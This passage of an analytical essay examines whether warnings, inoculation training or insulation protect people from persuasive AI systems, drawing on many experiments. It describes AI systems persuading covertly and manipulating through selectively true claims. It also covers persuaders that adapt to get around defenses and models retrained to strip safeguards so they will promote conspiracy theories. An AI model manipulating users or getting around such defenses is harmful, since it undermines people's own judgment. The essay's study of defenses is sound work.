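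A better explanation is that people need to see the argument they are meant to resist. In Orchinik and Rand's study, the model's arguments openly favored a position, so a warned person could look for what was left out. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued more after the stronger warning. But someone who accepts a suggested phrase while writing has nobody to argue with, and the phrase becomes part of her own text. Someone whose chatbot agrees with her about a quarrel has little reason to object.

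The shopping chatbot openly recommended the sponsored books, but much of its influence may have come from how it described the others. Its caveats about unsponsored books and its flat descriptions of them predicted people's choices better than its praise for the sponsored ones did. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which techniques the chatbot used. But if they reflect cause and effect, a "Sponsored" label marked the books the chatbot praised and missed the influence of how it described the rest. A shopper could discount the praise for a labeled book and still pass over a better book because the chatbot had made it sound dull.

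The hotel task is some evidence against this explanation. The hotel agent influenced people partly through how it selected and presented the options, yet LLMimic reduced its success by 15 percentage points, the largest drop of the three. However, that drop was not significant on its own, and LLMimic is a lesson that takes longer than a warning. No experiment has given the same warning to people who argue with an AI and people who write with its suggestions while keeping the topic and follow-up questions the same.

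Warnings may also work better when people have a view to defend. In both studies where warnings clearly weakened an AI's arguments, the AI mostly argued against something people already believed, so a warned person could resist simply by keeping that belief. The shoppers had no such belief to keep, since they hadn't chosen a book yet, and the flattering chatbot told people what they probably wanted to hear. This doesn't explain the writing study, because many people already have a view on the death penalty.

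It would still be bad news for the woman with the assistant, who has no settled opinion to return to. The people most like her in Orchinik and Rand's experiments started between 40 and 60 on the scale, but the researchers don't report how well the warning protected that group.

Differences in what the researchers measured explain less. They measured attitudes in both the political conversations and the writing study, but warnings worked only in the conversations. To avoid looking gullible, people who have just read a warning may understate how much their views changed, which could have inflated Orchinik and Rand's result. But warned writers had the same reason to understate a change, and their reported views still moved.

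The choice of measure matters much more when researchers ask people about the AI instead of the subject. The explicit banners on the flattering chatbot lowered people's opinion of it without clearly reducing its influence. In the hotel task, LLMimic players rated the agent as more truthful and more persuasive than video viewers did, but fewer of them chose its featured hotels. A company that measured only trust could therefore wrongly conclude that a label had worked or that a lesson had failed.

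Ibrahim and colleagues suggest why a label can change people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The label changes how people judge the chatbot when they stop to think about it, but flattery may work by making them feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. They also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions, so a political subject alone is not enough to make a warning work.

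### What nobody has tested

None of the experiments that found protection shows that it lasts. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, as did DiGiuseppe and Robison. The LLMimic participants faced the persuader in the same session as the tutorial, and MindFort's misleading essay came directly after each lesson. The authorship labels and the warnings to writers gave no protection even at first.

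A permanent banner would avoid the problem of people forgetting the warning, but someone who saw it every evening might soon stop reading it. The banners on the flattering chatbot stayed visible for only one eight-turn conversation, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond over a month.

The experiments don't cover repeated conversations with the same persuader either. Orchinik and Rand's participants talked to the persuader once, as did those in the LLMimic, flattery and shopping studies. MindFort gave people four lessons, but each used a different topic and a different kind of training. A persuader that people talk to daily could regain their trust after a warning, particularly if most of what it says turns out to be right.

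No one tested a persuader that knew about the defense and tried to defeat it. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave ChatGPT the question, the participant's answer and instructions to persuade truthfully, but no information about the warning. Orchinik and Rand don't describe telling their models about the warnings, and Fan and colleagues adapted their agents to people's demographics, not to the training those people had received. The shopping study came closest, because its chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality when the books carried "Sponsored" labels.

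## Whether resistance holds against a stronger, adaptive persuader

A defense that works in a trial today could fail later if the persuader becomes stronger and influences people more despite the defense, or if it adapts by switching to methods the defense doesn't cover.

### How strong AI persuaders are now

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of AI with human experts, collecting 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of their four experiments, the persuaders argued for British policies, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

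| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, the AI had an average effect of 13.9 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best individual human.

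Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where a tool showed them which of their earlier conversations had persuaded people and what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive, although the AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the researchers compared each group with the AI in the same experiment. The lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages, which is a form of insulation. The slowed AI sent about 55 words after a minute and a half, instead of 294 words in under a second.

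Hackenburg's team coached the persuaders but didn't prepare the listeners, so the 13.9-point effect was measured on unprepared people. They conclude that training human persuaders doesn't seem to close the gap, but they didn't test whether trained listeners could resist.

The slowed AI's results also hint at why the AI was so persuasive. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across all the human and AI persuader groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in average effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how inaccurate the partner actually was (a correlation of 0.05). At 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, they would have had about 23 seconds to consider each one.

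### What makes a model more persuasive

How much stronger AI persuaders could become depends on what makes them persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues, to measure how much each factor adds.

Making models bigger adds fairly little to their persuasiveness. The researchers estimate that a model built with ten times the computing power would move people 1.59 points further, and one with a hundred times the power 3.19 points further. Using personal information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for an opinion, never added more than one point.

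Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence also made them more persuasive. They moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The largest gains came from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from general text. In one method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's view. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Across all methods and models, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. For commercial models, though, choosing among replies added only 0.63 points on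 average. The researchers think this may be because those models' candidate replies are too similar for the choice to matter much.

The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive options they tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the estimate is 26.5. About 30% of the claims in these most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, but the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

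### If the persuader gets stronger

Suppose a warning removes a fixed share of whatever effect a persuader has. If E is the effect on people without a warning and s is the share the warning removes, then:

remaining effect = E × (1 − s)

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings removed 48.1% of an 8.42-point shift, leaving 4.4 points. If the persuader became twice as strong, 8.7 points would remain, about the shift in an unwarned person today. A persuader 1.9 times as strong, or 1 / (1 − 0.481), would cancel the benefit of this warning.

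All of this depends on the share staying constant as the persuader improves. The table compares a constant share with a constant 2.06 points, which is Orchinik and Rand's other estimate.

| What a warning removes | Left of an 8.4-point effect | Left of a 16.8-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 48.1% of the effect | 4.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 2.06 points | 6.4 points | 14.8 points |

Some evidence supports a constant share. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot moved people by about 13 points, whether or not they knew it was an AI. When researchers also disclosed that its purpose was to persuade, people moved by only 6.3 points. The disclosure removed nearly 7 points, which is about half of the effect and far more than 2.06. The experiment in which ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions also fits a constant share better. The AI moved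 people by the equivalent of 30 points on a 100-point scale, and the strongest warning removed about 8 of them.

But in that last case 8 points is only 28% of the effect, so the share may shrink as persuaders get stronger. We can't tell from these studies, because the warnings, subjects and AI models all differed. A proper test would give people the same warning, then have them discuss the same issue with either a weak or a strong persuader.

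An AI's persuasive effect may not double soon. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as they plotted it, each doubling in the number of claims would add about 2.6 points. To raise the effect from 13.9 points to 27.8, the AI would need to make about 1,500 claims in one conversation, more than anyone could read.

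This rough calculation only limits persuasion that relies on the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade people more. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the second explanation is right, a system that could predict that argument would need only a few claims. The small effect of personal information suggests that the models tested in 2025 couldn't do this, but it doesn't rule out that later models could.

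Persuasion may also have a more basic ceiling. *Levers* cites theories of communication that hold there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. It also notes that people may not want to spend long discussing politics with an AI unless someone pays them.

The effect of a conversation also fades. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But resistance fades as well. The climate text that Maertens and colleagues tested kept about 38% of its protective effect after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after the same period. These are very different measures, but they give no reason to think that resistance lasts longer than persuasion. An assistant that someone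 uses every evening can also renew its effect daily.

### If the persuader changes its technique

A persuader can also weaken the benefit of training by switching techniques. For example, a persuader might have two techniques, which move an untrained person by 10 and 8 points. If training people to recognize the stronger technique halves its effect, a fixed persuader that keeps using it will move them by 5 points, while an adaptive one will switch to the other technique and move them by 8. In a trial with the fixed persuader, the training would seem to remove half of the persuasive effect, but it would remove only a fifth against the adaptive one.

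An adaptive persuader always uses whichever technique has the largest effect left. If technique i has an effect of eᵢ and training removes a share rᵢ of it, then:

effect of an adaptive persuader = the largest value of eᵢ × (1 − rᵢ)

| Training | Effect of a fixed persuader | Effect of an adaptive persuader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Halves the first technique | 5 | 8 |
| Halves the first two | 5 | 6 |
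| Halves all three | 5 | 5 |
| Reduces all three by 30% | 7 | 7 |

The general training in the last row works better than the first lesson against an adaptive persuader. Someone who tested only against a fixed persuader would choose the first lesson, because it leaves 5 points rather than 7.

The numbers are invented, but real techniques may be even closer in effect. In the *Levers* study, the prompt that told models to use facts had an effect of about 10.6 points, and the next-best prompt had about 9.7. If training halved the effect of the first prompt only, the operator could switch to the second and lose less than a point. But models cited facts under all the prompts, and the prompts that produced more facts generally persuaded people more. Training that weakened the first prompt would therefore probably weaken the others somewhat.

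A persuader could adapt to people's resistance training without being told about it. The reward model in the *Levers* study learned which replies changed people's minds, whatever the reason. If the people in its training data had learned to object to emotional stories, those stories would have changed fewer minds and received lower scores. Once a defense became common, any system that learned from ordinary users would learn to get around it, even if nobody intended this.

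It wouldn't cost much either. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed for paid raters, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000. An operator might save this money by practicing on simulated people, but the persuader could then learn tactics that work less well on real people. Fan and colleagues conclude from their experiment that tests in which one AI persuades another may overestimate how easily humans give in to requests for money.

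There seems to be no published experiment that optimized a persuader against people trained to resist persuasion. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) is an early demonstration of the general method. They trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in simple games, then trained a second system to steer the first. The second system could also push new participants' choices toward a target by controlling what they saw or the rewards for their choices. The same method could work with data from people who had resistance training. But the participants in this study had no such training, and choosing between options in a game is very different from deciding whether it is wrong to eat animals.

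Nobody has measured how much protection people lose when the persuader adapts. The *Levers* results suggest the loss might be modest at present, because choosing the best of many replies added little to the persuasiveness of commercial models. But that method chose only among replies written under the same instructions. The researchers expect that choosing across different instructions would work better, and an adaptive persuader would do something closer to that.

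### How far general training escapes the problem

General training would solve the problem if it weakened every technique about equally, and some evidence is encouraging. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the warning's effect varied by topic or kind of argument. In the housing experiment, they randomly told the model to rely on either facts or emotional appeals, and a warning about one-sidedness applies to both.

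Inoculation also gives people some protection against arguments that the trainer never refuted. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) relies on this "umbrella protection" to argue that people should experience an AI's failures instead of just reading about them. But the studies that found umbrella protection used attacks that did not change in response to the person, so they don't show whether people can resist a persuader that adapts its arguments until one works.

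A defense can work against many kinds of argument and still miss other kinds of influence. Warnings helped people who were debating an AI, but they didn't clearly help people who wrote or shopped with a biased assistant. A persuader that has lost half its effect in open debate could therefore switch to influencing people through writing or shopping assistance.

Suppose the woman has learned to spot one-sided arguments about meat, and the assistant's arguments no longer move her much. The assistant might instead offer to plan her dinners for the week and describe the vegetarian dishes a little less appetizingly than the others, or suggest how to finish a sentence when she writes to a friend about her doubts. Neither gives her an argument to examine. A lesson could warn her about menus and suggested sentences too, but the trainer would again be listing techniques one at a time.

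Fan and colleagues tested a more general tutorial on how language models work, but it is unclear whether it helped, or why. If we don't know why a lesson works, we can't predict which persuasion techniques it will help people resist.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use AI as well. Writing a prebunking message usually requires experts and takes time, while false rumors can spread within hours. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could write the messages.

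Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting a rumor about voter fraud, along with official facts about election security, and asked it to write a refutation. They revised the instructions until the refutation needed no edits, then used the same instructions for four more rumors without editing the results. Before the 2024 election, 4,293 registered American voters read either one of these refutations or an article about remote work, and then read a Breitbart article promoting the rumor.

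Belief in the rumor rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had not seen a refutation, and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had. The effect was smaller a week later but still significant. Refutations protected people most against the most persuasive article, which claimed that voter lists were full of impossibly old people. That article raised belief by 1.01 points without a refutation and by only 0.05 with one.

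Linegar and colleagues found no sign that the refutations worked less well without human review. But only the refutation of the voter-fraud rumor had gone through human review, so a difference between rumors could have hidden a difference in quality. The study also included no refutations written entirely by people to compare with the AI's.

In the weeks before the same election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran a second experiment with 5,432 voters, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. They gave most of the treated voters a conversation with a chatbot that refuted the rumors, and a smaller group an article with the same content. On average, belief in the rumors was 0.32 points lower than in the control group immediately afterwards and 0.20 points lower after the election. The article reduced belief in the rumors about as much as the chatbot did. This is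 useful for defenders because articles are cheaper, but the article group was too small to reveal a modest difference.

People in the second experiment also became less inclined to believe rumors on a topic that the chatbot or article had not covered, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance. But participants read misleading articles only about the topic that had been covered, so the result doesn't show whether they would have resisted an argument for the other rumors. The two topics, voting by non-citizens and errors in voter lists, were also closely related, and some of the same facts about election security could make people doubt rumors about both.

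In both experiments, the AI already had the misleading article when it wrote the refutation. A live persuader responds to what the person says, so its exact arguments don't exist beforehand. A defender could easily ask a model to predict the likely arguments and refute them all in advance, but the reader's time would limit how many refutations could be used. If each took a minute to read, preparing for 37 claims would take more than twice as long as the conversation.

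The defenders in these experiments also had a reliable source to work from, the website of the government agency responsible for election security, whereas no agency can supply the correct answer about eating meat.

### Arguments with no trick in them

Most of the training described so far teaches people to recognize what is wrong with a message, such as a fake expert, a false choice or an appeal to fear. An AI may be able to persuade people without using any of these.

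In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made the AI persuasive.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
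| People thought they were in a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| The AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| The AI used no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly made the AI less persuasive. Knowing about its goal made no detectable difference, but the experiment could detect only large differences. The best estimate is that it reduced the AI's effect by about 17%. The results rule out a reduction of much more than half, so they are barely compatible with a warning effect as large as Orchinik and Rand's. The disclosure also gave people less information than Orchinik and Rand's warning did.

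The version in which the AI only tried to inform is a bigger problem for resistance training. It persuaded people about as much as the standard version, but there was no intent to persuade for a warning to reveal. A trained person could have looked for manipulation and correctly concluded that there wasn't any.

The shorter conversations contained about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2) but were no less effective, which makes it less likely that an AI persuades people by overwhelming them with claims. For these beliefs, whether a fact answers the person's own reasons may matter more than how many facts the AI offers.

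In a second experiment with 903 people, those who had already heard many arguments against their theory in everyday life, or had discussed it with people who disagreed, changed their minds about as much as everyone else. The treatment worked somewhat less well on people who remembered the earlier counterarguments as weak, as inoculation theory would predict. But the statistical evidence for this link is slight, and Costello and colleagues did not assign anyone to hear weak arguments, so these people may just be harder to convince by any argument.

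Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject because the evidence mostly favors one side, and the AI was arguing for that side. But evidence seems to matter in politics too. Scientific American reported that chatbots promoting candidates in experiments were less persuasive when they did not back up their arguments with evidence.

If AI persuades mainly through evidence, there is a limit to what training can achieve. In the conspiracy experiment, an AI without facts or reasoning had about 35% of the standard effect. If the effects of evidence and of everything else add up, a lesson that made people immune to everything except evidence would remove about a third of the AI's influence. To remove much more, it would have to make them respond less to evidence. That would also make them less likely to reach correct conclusions, which is bad for people who believe a false conspiracy theory and risky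 for people who are still making up their minds.

If people learn to reject emotional appeals and false claims, an adaptive persuader can switch to accurate, relevant facts and may remain just as persuasive. People would at least hear fewer lies. But AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) includes the researchers' warning that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

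The woman's assistant could work entirely this way. She would recognize its true statements about grasslands and small farmers as a slanted selection only if she knew what was missing, such as how most of the animals that supply her supermarket lived. A lesson can teach her to ask what a speaker has left out, but it can't answer that for every question that comes up in thirty conversations. She could ask the assistant for the other side, but the sponsor's instruction would shape that reply too.

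## How insulation works and where it fails

Insulation can work even if the woman doesn't know which facts the assistant has left out. How well it protects her depends on how much of the assistant's case for meat still reaches her and on who decides what to keep out.

### What each form keeps out

The simplest form of insulation is to avoid contact with the AI. She deletes the app, or a parent or regulator takes it away, and she loses the assistant's help with recipes as well as its attempts to persuade her. But people can avoid only the AI systems they know about. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. They didn't tell the forum's users, so even someone who had given up chatbots could have argued with one there. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes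 what those accounts wrote. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the fabricated identities and the demographic profiling, but only after the experiment had ended.

Filtering an assistant's output is less drastic than blocking the assistant. Software deletes or rewords advocacy before it reaches the user, who can still ask ordinary questions, such as how long to roast a carrot. The people who write the filter decide what counts as advocacy. Any advocacy they fail to recognize gets through, including a selection of true, neutrally worded statements that all favor one side.

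A filter could also let her read the assistant's case unaltered but not discuss it. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a single written message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more. Reading instead of talking would therefore remove 29% to 34% of the conversation's effect. However, she couldn't ask about the argument's weak points.

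A list of approved sources excludes anything that nobody has vetted, whereas a filter admits anything it doesn't recognize as advocacy. But the list's compilers decide what to include, so their own slant gets through. Some US political campaigns already run chatbots on such lists. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that exchanged text messages with voters before the 2026 midterm elections. The founder of one supplier, Convos.ai, says its agent discusses only the speeches, press releases and other material that the campaign loads into it. This makes the chatbot less likely to go off course, but it doesn't protect voters from persuasion, because all the material comes from the side trying to persuade them.

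A developer or regulator can limit an AI's speed and message length without restricting its content, so every argument can still reach the user, only more slowly. In the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI held to human speed and message length did no better than coached debaters, but it was still a very good persuader. The limits would also be less effective with an assistant that someone uses every day. The slowed AI made about a third as many claims per conversation, so over three evenings it could make about as many as the unrestricted AI made in one.

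The last form of insulation is a rule built into the AI model itself. A developer trains or instructs the model not to argue for certain things, or to use only accurate claims when it argues. The user needs no filter and may never learn that the rule exists. But the rule covers only that developer's models, and only the subjects and methods the developer thought of.

### When people saw less of something

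*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment that Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed about 23,000 Facebook users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources fell from about 54% of what people saw to about 36%. People saw less uncivil language and more from the other side, but there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of their attitudes, including political extremity and belief in false claims.

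Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, selected posts to move by their content instead of by who shared them. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Feelings toward the opposing party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among users for whom the extension moved these posts down the feed, and cooled by about the same amount among those for whom it moved them up.

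Filtering by content may work better because a filter on sources mostly removes harmless posts. Much of what a like-minded friend shares on Facebook has nothing to do with politics. But the experiments also differed in platform, length and outcome, and feelings toward a party may shift more easily than ideology. A cut of one third could also be too small to change opinions people have held for years.

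The extension also worked without X's cooperation, so a user could install something similar herself. But a filter for the woman's assistant would have a harder task. Hostility is usually clear from the wording of a single post, whereas to detect a one-sided selection of facts about farming, a filter would need to examine many replies and have the missing facts.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

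*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment close to the woman's situation. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

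Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to a persuasive conversation, whereas a real chatbot can't force anyone into one.

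The result suggests that limited contact protects people. The hidden persuader was active for eight weeks, but it could argue only when a conversation turned to that policy. People rarely open a chatbot to talk about economic policy, so they missed most of the persuasion.

But Kalla's study didn't test deliberate insulation, because no group had its access blocked, filtered or time-limited for comparison with free access. The covert chatbot and the open persuader differed in how often they argued, but the covert one also had to hide what it was doing, which can weaken persuasion by itself. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the chatbot to conceal its intent reduced its persuasive effect by about 60%.

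If concealment reduced the effect of Kalla's chatbot by the same share, the effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.15. The measured effect was about a quarter of that, leaving a substantial gap that limited contact might explain. This calculation is rough because choosing a book is unlike forming a view on economic policy. Timing could also account for some of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end, when some of the covert arguments would have been weeks old.

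Hidden persuasion can work very well when people can't avoid the subject. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, Anthropic had 50 professional analysts use its coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory program for an invented farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. They didn't know that a coin flip had decided which option their agent would favor. The agent had to argue honestly and give up its position if the evidence went against it.

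The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who already had a preference gave it up in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Most of them (77%) reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% acknowledged this. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the AI's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

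Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, and a technical choice between two reasonable methods is easier to change than a political opinion. Still, differences in contact could explain the contrast with Kalla's result. The analysts had to face all four choices to finish the job, so the agent could argue about each one.

The woman is closer to the analysts than to Kalla's participants because she raises the question of meat herself, every evening. To measure what insulation would do for her, researchers would have to give people like her the same persuasive assistant and randomly assign half of them a filter or a daily time limit.

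### Why AI persuasion is hard to find outside the laboratory

Kalla's finding supports an argument that other writers had made about attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, a step researchers skip when they pay people to sit down with a chatbot. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching voters and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is cheaper, but by much less than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

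Most texts sent by the campaign chatbots don't lead to a conversation. A partner at the consulting firm Vector Political told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. Even if each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average effect would be about 0.12 points per text. The text and conversation counts are the firm's own, and one voter may have received several texts.

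In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) takes the stronger position that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, the effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them.

The 2026 midterms are consistent with his view but don't prove it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their allies, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated ads, and that the Democrats still won. Foreign influence operations had trouble reaching voters. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, said that reaching people is the first hurdle and that most small operations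 fail to clear it.

An election result can't show how much any of this moved voters, though, because nobody knows what the result would have been without it. Many of the ads were also doctored images or absurd scenes, so they are weak evidence about long conversations, where AI is most persuasive in experiments. Another researcher told CNA that some operations may have gone unnoticed. This evidence doesn't justify Tadepalli's unqualified "no". Kalla's experiment supports him better because it had a control group, but it tested only one covert approach on one policy.

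People's limited attention protects them from persuaders they don't know, but it gives little protection from an assistant they already consult. People also seem likely to continue a conversation once they start it. In the *Levers* experiments, participants could collect their fixed fee after two turns, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

### Limits on what the persuader may say

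A rule built into a persuasive AI still works when the AI has someone's full attention. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested one such rule as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory.

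The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed and the second used the standard model, and both were allowed to invent evidence. The third used the standard model, instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of false claims, which the team measured using another AI with web access.

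| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Without the rule, the AI could promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it could refute one. With the rule, it lost 62% of its power to promote theories but kept most of its power to refute them. The team didn't preregister the third experiment and recruited its participants separately, but the difference is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

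Much of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI didn't try to promote the theory it was assigned. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations where the accurate version was told to promote a theory. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as the standard model. So accuracy itself removed about a third of the persuasive effect, and the AI's failure to argue the assigned side accounts for most of the rest of the reduction.

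This matters for any question the facts don't clearly settle. A model that has to be accurate may end up arguing against a false conspiracy theory, but it has little reason to argue against the claim that eating meat is fine. For the woman, the rule might remove only the smaller share, or less if the assistant wasn't lying to begin with. Even without the rule, false claims seem to have mattered less than one might expect. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, the two unrestricted versions still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, and note that it leaves a fact-checker nothing to flag.

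The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards in place. Each model was told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points, because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A developer can evidently build a capable model that won't follow such an instruction, but three of the four had not done so.

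Refusals also depend on the subject. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on topics such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Yet in the other team's study, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of its conversations. The two teams may not have tested the same version of Claude, but the simplest explanation is that Claude was trained to refuse to promote terrorism but not conspiracy theories. Developers are also unlikely to train models to refuse to defend ordinary practices such as eating meat.

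A persuader can also choose which model to use. In the first experiment, researchers made the version without safeguards by retraining a standard GPT-4o to stop refusing. Rules built into a model therefore restrain only operators who leave them in place, who may include a meat producers' association that only adds a line to the system prompt.

### When insulation beats training

Insulation and training can be compared by the total influence that each leaves. Suppose that a persuader makes many attempts and that, without any defense, each attempt adds the same amount to its influence. Call that undefended total 1. Insulation blocks a share s of the attempts, but each one that gets through may move people more, because they have had no practice. Call this factor v. Training blocks nothing and removes a share r of the effect of every attempt. Then:

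influence left by insulation = (1 − s) × v

influence left by training = 1 − r

Insulation is better when (1 − s)v is smaller than 1 − r. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts (s = 0.9) and the ones that get through move unpractised people 1.5 times as much (v = 1.5). The influence left is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. A warning that removes 48% of the influence (r = 0.48), as Orchinik and Rand's did on their more favorable estimate, leaves 0.52. Unpractised people would have to be more than 5.2 times as easy to persuade (0.52 / 0.1) for training to leave less influence than the filter.

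A weaker filter loses this advantage. If v is still 1.5, the filter has to block at least 65% of attempts to match the warning. A filter that blocks 50% leaves 0.75, and one that blocks a third, about the size of the cut in like-minded sources on Facebook, leaves 1.0, the same as having no defense.

The comparison can reverse when a single contact is enough. Suppose the first attempt that gets through has the full effect and later ones add nothing. What matters then is the chance that at least one attempt out of n gets through:

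influence left by insulation = (1 − sⁿ) × v

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through | Left by insulation | Left by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.44 | 0.52 |

The filter blocks 90% of attempts in every row. But over thirty evenings the woman would almost certainly have one unfiltered conversation, and it would sway her more than it would sway someone with no defense. To match the warning over thirty attempts, the filter would have to block 98.6% of them.

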